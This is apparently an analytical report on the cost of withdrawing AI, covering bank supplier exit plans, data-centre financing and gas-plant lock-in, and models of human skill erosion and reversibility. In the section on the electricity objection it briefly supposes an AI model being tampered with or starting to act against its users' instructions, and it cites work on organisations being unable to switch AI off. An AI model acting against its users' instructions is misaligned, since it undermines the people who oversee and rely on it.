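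A bank's old software may be a better fallback than its staff. For decades, lenders have used simple scorecards that, for example, add points for a steady income and subtract them for missed payments. The FSB gives the example of a lender that plans to run its earlier non-AI model alongside a new machine-learning one to compare the results. A bank that does this keeps a working substitute at little extra cost, although staff might have to go back to copying figures from payslips. Loan screening is therefore one of the easier uses of AI to reverse.

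### Do exit plans work?

There is very little direct evidence on whether exit plans work. Banks rarely publish the results of their exit tests, and nobody seems to have compared a set of plans with what happened when banks used them. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* relays a warning from the company Copla that a bank may have the right to end a contract but be unable to leave the supplier in practice. Copla has a commercial interest in DORA compliance, but the concern is reasonable. The Act doesn't require a bank to switch suppliers to test its plan, so some banks may only discuss the plan in a meeting.

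The European Central Bank (ECB) found cyber and technology weaknesses at 92% of lenders in its latest annual review, according to Walker (2026) in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. This is only a rough guide to how well prepared banks are, because the figure covers technology risk in general and doesn't show how many had poor exit plans.

Suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) puts their share of cyber incidents at euro area banks at about one in five. But most of these incidents probably ended when somebody fixed the fault, without any bank having to use its exit plan.

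In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts from a system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to one built by its new owner's technology company. The data transferred intact, but the new system failed immediately, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Normal service didn't fully return until December, and regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. Replacing a bank's whole computer system is far harder than replacing one AI model. But TSB had years to prepare and its old supplier was still operating, whereas a bank whose AI supplier suddenly failed would have neither advantage.

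### When every bank leaves at once

DORA makes each firm assess whether its own supplier would be hard to replace. The main gap in this approach is that an exit plan can work for one bank but fail when hundreds of banks need to replace the same supplier at once.

Suppose three AI suppliers handle 50, 30 and 20 million requests a day, and the two smaller ones are running at 80% of their capacity. If the largest fails, the others can take on only 12.5 million more requests a day, a quarter of what its customers need. A bank that had tested switching to one of them would have passed easily, because its test added only a few thousand requests. In a real failure, banks could perhaps pay for priority, but other customers would then get even less.

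Banks rely on many of the same suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, three companies accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named. The FSB identified this concentration as a key vulnerability the same year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). In *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, a study for the ECB, Weistroffer (2026) adds that banks can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks. One failure could stop lending at one bank and fraud checks at another.

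Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the ECB advises financial firms to map their AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks across several companies and regions. This is good advice for any one bank, but it helps less if all the banks choose the same fallback. The standard form for the contract registers has a space for the alternative supplier a bank has identified, so supervisors could count how often each one appears and compare the total with that supplier's spare capacity.

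Banks could also rehearse a shared failure, and the FSB suggests joint exercises with AI suppliers. In Britain, an industry group keeps a library of emergency scenarios for banks to practise, and in 2026 it added some involving AI. In the one the FSB describes, criminals use AI to create fake staff accounts inside a bank, which is a different problem from losing the AI the bank relies on.

A plan to switch between outside suppliers is useless if all of them are unavailable. A fault at a cloud company that several developers share could cause this for a few hours, and a government order could cause it for much longer. Banks that had kept their old scorecards, or an open-weight model on their own computers, could continue lending. The rest would need people to review loan applications. If 100 banks each needed another 80 reviewers, they would be looking for 8,000 at once, and many of the banks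 would probably be counting on the same former loan officers and staffing agencies.

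## Data centres: the capital and politics behind AI

When a bank changes AI suppliers, the old supplier has to find other work for the computers the bank was using. Those computers sit in data centres, large buildings that also house the equipment to power and cool them. Companies have spent so much on data centres that they have good reason to resist any move to use less AI, much as the owners of coal plants resisted closure. But most of the money goes on chips that last a few years, whereas a coal plant can last half a century.

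### What lasts and what doesn't

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt data centre at $8.2 billion. Such a site draws as much electricity as about 170,000 American homes. The table breaks this cost down by part and also lists the cost of a gas-fired power plant of the same size, which some sites have. The gas plant's cost is an average based on Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, which puts the cost of 378 gigawatts of planned plants at more than $647 billion.

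| Part | Cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | $5.6 billion | One to six years |
| Building, with cooling and electrical equipment | $2.2 billion | About 20 years for the shell, less for the equipment |
| Substations and grid connection | $0.4 billion | About 20 years |
| Gas plant, if there is one | $0.3 billion | About 30 years |

The 20-year figure for buildings and grid connections comes from the newsletter ARPU. The lifespan of a chip is more disputed. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports that technical estimates have converged on one to three years, but the big cloud companies mostly spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts. Owners may replace chips that still work. If a site can't get more electricity, for example, a newer chip could do more computing with the power an old one uses.

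An owner who replaces the computers every five years will spend $22.4 billion on them over 20 years at today's prices, and $2.6 billion on the building and its power supply. This makes AI's capital much easier to run down than coal's. A data centre whose owner stopped buying chips would fall far behind within five or six years.

The site may keep its value longer than the hardware. The law firm BCLP's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) points out that scarce power and a ready site can still be valuable when the hardware needs replacing. Other businesses could use them too, so a closed data centre's grid connection is less of a loss to its owner than the railway line to a closed coal mine.

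### Over $3 trillion in commitments

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count cited in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (The Next Web, 2026). The total includes $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. According to 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), Meta has committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that have yet to begin, with payments on the longest spread over 30 years.

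The total is only a rough measure of investment in AI, because it includes some unrelated spending, such as Amazon's content deals, and leaves out existing leases and debts. But the five companies' capital spending has also grown from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026. For the first time, that would be more than the companies bring in from their operations.

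Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American data centre investment will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with about 2.4% for American railway investment between 1865 and 1890. His projection assumes that companies finish 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, but many of the planned centres may never be built. He has also raised his estimate from 2.8% in a draft six months earlier.

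The boom has done surprisingly little for the American economy so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data centre investment had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output.

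This seems to clash with an earlier calculation by Furman, who found that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in early 2025 without data centres and related technology (Lichtenberg, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, October 2025). Furman simply subtracted this spending from the growth figures, whereas the 2026 estimate allows for imports and for the lower interest rates that would have helped housing and other industries without the boom.

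In the same model, an end to both the building boom and the share price gains would cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Furman says this would not resemble a recession, though he stresses that it is only one model. It could understate the damage if several large lenders got into trouble at the same time. Still, a government that halted construction would probably have more to fear from investors than from mass unemployment.

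### Who would pay for a halt?

The loss from closing a data centre early would depend heavily on how much notice its owner got. Suppose the owner of the $8.2 billion site expects its computers to last five years and everything else 20. If the government closed the site two years after it opened, the owner would lose about $5.7 billion of its original investment. If the owner knew from the start that the site had to close after five years, it would not replace the computers and would lose about $2 billion, a quarter of the original cost. A coal plant with a 45-year life that closed after five years would lose almost nine-tenths of its value.

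A ban on new data centres would hurt chipmakers, builders and anyone with a half-finished site, but it could help the owners of existing sites by limiting competition. The industry would therefore not be united against every kind of restriction.

Contracts also determine who would bear the loss. Meta's $30 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture, 80% of which Meta sold to the investment firm Blue Owl. The venture borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds, and the asset manager PIMCO bought nearly $18 billion of them, according to slides from Columbia Business School. Meta will rent the site under five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049. It can leave at the end of any lease, but the site then goes up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum.

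That guarantee weakens Meta's incentive to leave. If the rent only covers repaying the bonds over 20 years at 6.58% interest, each four-year lease costs about $10 billion, and the venture still owes about $24 billion when the first lease ends in 2033. Suppose the guarantee covers this debt and the best offer for the site is $10 billion. Meta would have to pay $14 billion to leave. If it stayed until 2037, it would pay $10 billion in rent. The debt would have fallen to about $20 billion, so leaving then would cost another $10 billion if the best offer was the same. Ignoring interest on the earlier payment, staying four more years would cost Meta only $6 billion extra. Meta would therefore be better off keeping the site even if it was worth only $7 billion to the company over those years, less than the $10 billion rent, which is similar to why an old coal plant stays open.

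Shareholders of the five companies would bear much of the loss on computers, which the companies have mostly bought with their own money. Columbia Business School reports that pension funds, property trusts and infrastructure investors hold a growing share of the claims on buildings. Specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets, according to Chicago Booth. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy capacity that one of these companies, CoreWeave, can't sell, in a deal worth $6.3 billion. In a slump, Nvidia could lose new orders and also have to pay to use chips it had already sold.

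Shareholders have already taken some losses. On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index weighted towards technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters reported that investors worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction.

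This is only partial evidence of what a halt would do, because the companies still had their data centres and spending commitments. But a fall in share prices doesn't shut down any computers, so investors can lose a great deal of money while the service continues.

### Money and votes

Data centres can create political support for themselves, much as roads and fuel taxes did in Unruh's account. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them, data centres provide about a third of the county government's revenue, largely through a tax on the computers inside. A computer's taxable value falls quickly with age, so the county benefits when owners keep buying new ones. Other places give up revenue to attract data centres, often by exempting the equipment from sales tax.

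Suppliers and lenders also want construction to continue. Gas turbine makers, for example, have years of orders to fill. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that cloud companies have reason to promote AI whichever model wins, because they sell the computing that all models need. It says they also protect themselves by tying their future to the government's ambitions for national dominance.

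The industry has also spent heavily on elections. The campaign group Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

But AI investment supports few jobs compared with British coal mining, which still employed more than 150,000 people in 1984. A data centre needs thousands of builders for a few years and then perhaps a few hundred permanent staff. Many of the manufacturing jobs are abroad; Furman assumes that America imports close to 90% of the computers.

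Opponents have organised quickly. Rives and Dlin (2026) report that rural residents in Michigan rallied against a multibillion-dollar AI campus planned for farmland. In August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas and a former supporter of data centres, imposed a moratorium on new ones after political pressure over their use of water and power, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *AI boom makes U.S. top builder of new gas-fired power plants* (2026).

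Three months later the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reports that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

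Opposition to data centres is different from opposition to using AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still not want a data centre next door. A company that can't build in Michigan may build in Ohio, and even a national moratorium would only limit the supply of computing. That might make AI more expensive, but it wouldn't restore the staff that offices had replaced with AI.

### Gas plants built for AI

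Gas-fired plants for data centres are the clearest case of AI adding to carbon lock-in. Developers can avoid a wait of about seven years for a grid connection by generating power on site, according to Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading*. The table shows how fast American plans have grown, using figures from Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects. The January figures appeared in Martos (2026), in *Betting big on data centers*, and in news reports of it. "In development" covers everything from newly announced plants to those under construction.

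| Date | All US gas plants in development | Plants to power data centres directly |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 85 gigawatts | 4 gigawatts |
| January 2026 | 252 gigawatts | 97 gigawatts |
| Mid-2026 | 378 gigawatts | 189 gigawatts |

Many of these plants will never be built. Only 16.9 of the 189 gigawatts were under construction in mid-2026, and Martos told Axios in *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) that it was nearly impossible to guess which proposals were "pie in the sky". About 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically begun operating, according to an estimate by Michael Thomas of the data company Cleanview, reproduced by Human Progress. At that rate, the 189 gigawatts would yield about 57. The share could be lower this time because of turbine shortages and local opposition, or higher because the buyers are wealthy.

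Construction seems to be accelerating. In October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported that operating capacity at such plants had nearly doubled since June and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, counted 165 gigawatts of American proposals, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*. The counts use different definitions, and BloombergNEF's covers all data centres, including those that do little AI work.

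Particle.news' *Data Centers Drive U.S. Gas Power Boom* cites an estimate that the 252 gigawatts planned in January would emit 12.1 billion tons of carbon dioxide over their lifetimes, or about 48 million tons per gigawatt. The 16.9 gigawatts under construction for data centres would therefore add about 0.8 billion tons to committed emissions. If 57 gigawatts went ahead, they would add 2.7 billion tons, about 2% of what the world can still emit for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. Emissions could be higher if the plants run around the clock, as data centres do.

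Demand from data centres is also keeping some old plants open. According to The Chicago Focal's *AI Data Center Demand Forces Illinois to Keep Fossil Fuel Plants Running* (2026), state reports in Illinois found that this demand was delaying the closure of coal and gas plants, and that some plants that run only when demand is high would stay open until 2033. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) found that coal retirements had slowed across the country. Federal policy has contributed to this too. In May 2025, for instance, the Department of Energy ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open when it was days from closing.

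*As coal burn declines* (Walton, 2026) reports that the US government's energy statisticians still expect coal use to fall, with renewable power meeting most of the growth in the country's electricity demand. Data centres are more likely to slow coal's decline than to reverse it, and they may contribute more to lock-in through new gas plants.

BloombergNEF warns that gas plants meant to be temporary could stay in service after the data centres they supply connect to the grid. If demand for computing collapsed in 2035, a plant with a grid connection could stay open and sell its electricity to other customers. Giving up AI would therefore not necessarily end the emissions from plants built to power it.

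How long on-site generation lasts depends partly on the equipment. Some developers use generators mounted on lorries, which they can move or resell when a grid connection arrives, while a large turbine plant is much more likely to stay. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) recommends requiring an environmental assessment before any major expansion of AI infrastructure. An assessment would be most useful then, because changing the power supply costs far less before construction than after.

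### Owners can be trapped when users aren't

Investment in AI has run well ahead of its use. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all, even though data centre investment had climbed sharply. A firm that has never used AI can't have become dependent on it. The $3 trillion therefore measures what owners stand to lose, and is a poor guide to how hard it would be for users to stop.

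Owners can also lose nearly everything while the service continues. After the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, several companies that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and others bought their networks cheaply and kept them running. AI data centres could be resold in the same way. A buyer who paid $2 billion for an $8.2 billion data centre could charge much less for computing and still make a profit. Lower prices would attract more users and give existing ones less reason to keep people practised at working without AI, so a crash that ruined investors could leave the public more dependent on AI than before.

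Users can also depend on AI when no owner has much at stake. A hospital might run an open-weight model on old computers it has already paid for, and still have no staff who could do the work without it. Compensation can reduce owners' resistance to closure, as Germany's payments to its lignite companies did, but it does little to reduce users' dependence. Even if a government bought out every data centre investor, the bank that screens loans with AI would still be 80 reviewers short.

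## How quickly withdrawal could become too costly

The bank that is 80 loan reviewers short could still stop using AI if it accepted months of delays and paid to hire and train people. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on what the bank would gain by stopping.

### What "too costly" means

Withdrawing AI is too costly when it would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose a country's hospitals all use one AI system to schedule operations, and the government discovers a flaw that will do €4 billion of harm before engineers can fix it. If this happens in the system's first year, going back to human schedulers would cost €1 billion, so the government should do it. If the government discovers the same flaw five years later, when most of the schedulers have left, going back would cost €6 billion, and it would do better to tolerate the flaw until it is fixed.

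A government may also be unable to impose a withdrawal that is worth the money. If the flaw threatened €10 billion of harm over twenty years, spending €6 billion now to avoid it would be sensible. But patients would have their operations cancelled this year, and most of the people spared later would never know it. Sometimes the obstacle is a shortage of people who can still do the work, rather than money.

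Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system can still be unable to do so because it has no workable alternative. In their view, the ability to withdraw depends on whether people can take the work back in practice.

### The electricity objection

Giving up AI may become ruinous because it is so useful, as is already the case with electricity. A country that shut down its power grid would lose its water supply, its hospitals and most of its economy, yet hardly anyone thinks adopting electricity was a mistake. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that people who rely on AI will find it increasingly hard to work without it, but accepts that preferring help can simply be efficient.

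The objection is right that a high withdrawal cost doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Dependence becomes a problem when somebody may need to stop the system. Power companies sometimes cut off a district to prevent wildfires, but nobody expects to have to switch off all electricity for good. The reasons to stop an AI model are more plausible: it might turn out to have a dangerous flaw, an attacker might have tampered with it, or it might start acting against its users' instructions. Thousands of organisations can use the same model, so a flaw in it would affect all of them at once, whereas a cracked turbine affects one power station.

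Dependence is also a problem when the people exposed to the risk did not choose it. A hospital patient has no say in whether the staff can still plan a treatment by hand, whereas a novelist who can no longer write without a chatbot chose to rely on it and bears the consequences.

People keep backups even for electricity where an outage could kill, which is why hospitals have generators and test them regularly. The equivalent for AI is people who can still do the work without it. Researchers have tried to calculate how quickly they would lose that ability.

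### A model of declining skill

Park and colleagues built a model of how skill and delegation affect each other. Its main equation gives the speed at which human skill changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

- *H* is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and dH/dt is the rate at which it changes over time.
- *D* is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI.
- *α* is the learning rate and *β* is the forgetting rate.
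- *ε* is a small number, normally 0.01, that lets people start learning again from nothing, for example through a training course.

The term before the minus sign represents learning. It includes the factor (1 − D) because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. They learn slowly when they have little skill to build on and when they are close to mastery. The term after the minus sign represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

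In the simulations, α is 0.05 and β is 0.03. With those values, someone at half skill slowly improves if they delegate 40% of the work but slowly gets worse if they delegate 50%.

In a second equation, people delegate more work to the AI when its capability, *K*, exceeds their own skill, and also when the people around them are delegating. As their skill falls, the gap widens, so they delegate more. If *K* is below 1, a population can settle at either full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation.

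When people delegate everything, they stop learning and their skill halves in a time of about 0.69/β. The table shows this halving time for the rates that Park and colleagues took from studies of students, doctors, drivers and pilots.

| Skill | Forgetting rate | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.047 a session | 15 sessions |
| Finding growths in a colonoscopy | 0.02 a week | 35 weeks |
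| Spatial memory of people who use satellite navigation | 0.01 a month | 6 years |
| Airline pilots' awareness of the flight | 0.002 a month | 29 years |

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people and varied the AI's capability, *K*. When *K* was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. Average skill fell to 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply.

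### How good is the evidence for a threshold?

Park and colleagues calculated each forgetting rate in the table from a single measured decline, assuming that skill falls exponentially. An exponential curve can be fitted to any single decline, so the fit is no evidence that the equation is right. The calculation also leaves out learning, although the Polish doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. If delegation works as the model assumes, doctors who used AI for every patient would lose half their skill in about 18 weeks instead of 35. If the doctors had only become less attentive, there may be no loss of skill to project.

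Park and colleagues have more data on school maths. They fitted the equation to 102 average scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and it accounted for 95% of the variation. But the equation needs a starting score for each country, and scores differ much more between countries than over time, so a model that predicted only small changes from the starting scores would fit well too. Internet adoption is also a poor measure of how much maths students delegate to machines.

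The measure of AI capability is also weak because it relies on test scores, and a model can match doctors on a written exam without being able to do a doctor's job. Park and colleagues divided each model's score by an expert's on four tests, which covered general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 reached 0.86 on this measure in March 2023, just past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 two years later.

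The threshold also depends on where the simulation starts. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them. In a supplementary analysis, Park and colleagues started people at 0.95 with almost no delegation, and skill stayed near 1 for every value of *K* below 1. An already expert workforce might therefore be much safer than the threshold suggests. Park and colleagues call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

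*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) finds only correlational support for the idea that people can get stuck in one of two states. It proposes a direct test, in which researchers make a tool more available to a group of people and then less available. If the same people rely on the tool more as availability falls than they did at the same level of availability as it rose, their reliance has become harder to reverse.

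### Is the loss irreversible?

Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They reason that people who have lost all their skills relearn at a speed of α × ε, so recovery takes about 1/(αε). When ε is 0.01, that is 100/α, or 2,000 time units in the simulations.

This conflicts with their own equation. People do relearn at α × ε at the very beginning, but they speed up as they regain skill to build on. If we set *D* to zero, as a complete withdrawal of AI would, the equation gives

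time from zero to half skill = [ln(0.51/0.50) − ln(0.01)] / (1.01 × α) ≈ 4.6/α.

With α at 0.05, that is about 92 units of time, not 2,000. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 78 units, which is much closer. If ε were ten times smaller, because the textbooks and training courses had mostly gone, recovery would take about 6.9/α, which is only 50% longer.

Very slow recovery must therefore come from a small α, meaning that people learn slowly even when they do all the work themselves. Nobody has measured α well. Park and colleagues set it to 1.0 when they estimated the forgetting rates, used 0.05 in the simulations, and got 0.013 from the school scores. If 0.013 is a yearly rate, as the dates of the tests suggest, recovering to half skill would take about 350 years, and so would reaching it for children who start with no maths. Yet the average 15-year-old in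 2003 had already reached 0.64 on the paper's scale.

### Why people might not go back

Even if people can relearn a skill fairly quickly, they may not want to. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who work either with AI or without it and tend to copy whoever is doing better. In the model, the value of unaided work equals the person's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1. Work with AI has the same value, *b*, for everyone.

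A population of experts adopts AI only if *b* is above 1. If everyone already uses AI and has forgotten how to work without it, someone who gives it up produces almost nothing at first and improves with practice. Others follow only if the output of someone who quits, averaged over the time before that person goes back to AI, exceeds *b*. In Lambiotte's main example, this happens only when *b* is below 0.32. If *b* is 0.6, experts would not adopt AI, but a population that depends on it would keep it even though its members would eventually do better without it, which is lock-in in the strict sense.

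The 0.32 figure depends on how fast people relearn, but not on how fast they forget. If they relearn twice as fast, they start going back once *b* is below 0.49. In this model, a retraining programme would make a return to unaided work more likely, but a tool that only slowed forgetting would not.

How fast people forget affects how quickly they become trapped. Lambiotte temporarily raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. The whole population went back to working mostly without AI if the increase lasted 15 units of time, but never did if it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the point of no return comes after roughly four months. When people forgot at a quarter of the speed, it came after about 37 weeks.

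Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, so four months is an illustration, not a forecast. In the model, people copy a skilled colleague without considering that their own skill has gone, and they can't plan ahead, whereas a real firm could retrain its staff before switching off the AI.

In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) study a similar population and emphasise an effect that works against lock-in. AI-assisted work tends to look alike, so it loses value as more people produce it. If it loses enough value, some people keep working without AI and the population never becomes locked in. A developer that made its model's output more varied would improve the product but also weaken this effect.

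### When careful users have to keep up

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's model to show how sensible individual choices could lower everyone's standards. The value of delegating to one user is

U = P(n)/C + r × n,

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort involved, and *r* is what a user gains from each other person who works the same way. In Arthur's version, adoption only ever makes a technology more attractive. Hila argues that beyond some point *P* falls, because unchecked errors spread and people get worse at spotting them.

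Suppose *C* is 2, *r* is 0.01, and the quality of the work is 10 until 500 people delegate, then falls by 0.01 with each additional user. With 500 users, delegating is worth 10/2 + 5 = 10 to each of them. With 1,000 users, quality has halved to 5, but delegating is worth 5/2 + 10 = 12.5, so each user has more reason to continue than before.

Hila compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, two consultants might compete for clients. If both check what the AI writes, each earns 3. If only one checks, that one earns nothing and the faster rival earns 4. If neither checks, their reputations suffer and each earns 1. Skipping the checks pays better whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn 1 instead of 3.

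The argument is plausible, but Hila has no data on whether quality has started to fall or when it would. AI models are also improving, which could raise quality faster than careless use lowers it. Hila suggests that a stubborn minority who keep checking could stop standards from collapsing, or that employers or regulators could change the incentives by requiring disclosure and audits. If neither happens, a profession that has stopped checking its work may not notice when it has a good reason to withdraw the AI.

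### Software, skills and staff

Organisations can change their software much faster than they can rebuild the skills they have lost.

| Change | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one model with another | Minutes | Palantir's experience at the Pentagon |
| Rebuilding and approving what surrounds the model | About seven months | The Pentagon's removal of Claude |
| Losing half of a skill through full delegation | 35 weeks to 29 years | Doctors' and pilots' rates in Park and colleagues |
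| Losing half of a profession's experts when recruitment stops | 20 years | The illustration below |

A vendor switch requires only the changes in the first two rows. A general withdrawal also requires people who can do the work, and those people may forget how or leave.

To illustrate the second case, suppose a profession has 1,000 experts with 40-year careers, and 25 retire each year. If it recruits no one, 750 experts are left after ten years and 500 after twenty. If those 500 have also been forgetting at the pilots' rate, they have 62% of their old skill, and without AI the profession can do about 31% of the work it once did. At the doctors' rate, forgetting reduces the profession's capacity much sooner than retirement does. After two years 950 experts are left, but they have only an eighth of their old skill.

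If a recruit needs five years of training beside an experienced colleague, this profession must start recruiting again within 35 years, because after that none of the remaining experts will have five years left to teach.

Rohde calls this kind of loss capability debt, because an organisation maintains its output now by running down skills it will need later. The loss includes institutional memory, the knowledge of how a system developed and why it works as it does. Experts hired from elsewhere wouldn't have that knowledge, so a firm could return to full staffing and still struggle to run its own systems.

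### How much people use AI now

Surveys of American firms give very different figures for AI use because they ask different questions. The US Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks. Under an older question about producing goods and services, the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then began asking about any business function, and the share under that question rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early autumn 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Use is higher among large firms, at 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

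Other sources give higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026, though that figure appears to come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may be quicker to adopt new technology than most businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms.

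Many workers use AI, but not for much of the day. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed Americans used it for work in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. They used it for 6.3% of all working hours. A study by Gallup and two partners found that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 2026).

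Judging by these figures, the American economy as a whole could still have absorbed a general withdrawal in mid-2026. According to Nordqvist, generative AI was saving 2.2% of working hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. If workers had kept their old skills, replacing AI would have taken roughly that much extra work. Most firms also still had the staff. In a Census survey that ended in February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their headcount, and slightly more had added staff because of it than had cut them.

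Some people would lose far more than the average, such as programmers who give whole projects to AI agents. Hours are also an imperfect measure of delegation, because someone can spend five minutes instructing an agent that then does a day's work. In the model of Park and colleagues, people delegate more and more once AI is better than they are. Despite these limitations, the figures fit poorly with AI having crossed that threshold in 2023, because three years later most Americans were still doing most of their work without it.

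### How much practice would be enough?

Park and colleagues propose that people do 20% of their tasks without AI, equivalent to one day in a five-day week. They report that this preserves 92% more skill, a relative increase that raises average skill from 0.159 to 0.305 when *K* is 0.9. An average of 0.305 is still well below 0.5, the level they treat as resilient. Reaching 0.5 takes two days a week without AI.

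No single figure will suit every job. If a rule fixes the share of work that people delegate, and we ignore the tiny ε, the equation implies that skill settles at

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D).

With one day in five free of AI, *D* is 0.8 and the last fraction is 4. Skill then settles at 0.6 if people learn ten times as fast as they forget, and at 0.96 if they learn a hundred times as fast. In the simulations, people learn less than twice as fast as they forget. That seems pessimistic, given how well the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study could still fly by hand.

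It may be better for a few people to practise a lot than for everyone to practise a little. In one of Lambiotte's examples, skill held by people already working without AI did about three times as much to bring a population back to unaided work as the same amount of skill held by others. A hospital department could apply this by having one planner in five work by hand for several months at a time, in rotation. Those planners would be slower, so managers would have to avoid penalising them for it.

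As AI improves, practising without it means giving up more output. The office that writes 100 reports a week with AI and 80 without would lose 4% of its output by working one day in five unaided. If AI made its staff ten times as productive as they are unaided, the same rule would reduce output by 18%, and the temptation to drop it would be much stronger.

Whether that is worth paying depends on how likely the office is to need its old skills. The same is true of the hospitals that schedule operations with AI. Suppose that keeping enough human schedulers practised costs €100 million a year, or €500 million over five years, and reduces the cost of withdrawal from €6 billion to €2 billion. If the flaw appears, the government can then pay €2 billion to stop using the system instead of suffering €4 billion of harm, which saves €2 billion. Keeping the schedulers practised is therefore worth €500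 million if the chance of a flaw over those five years is more than one in four.
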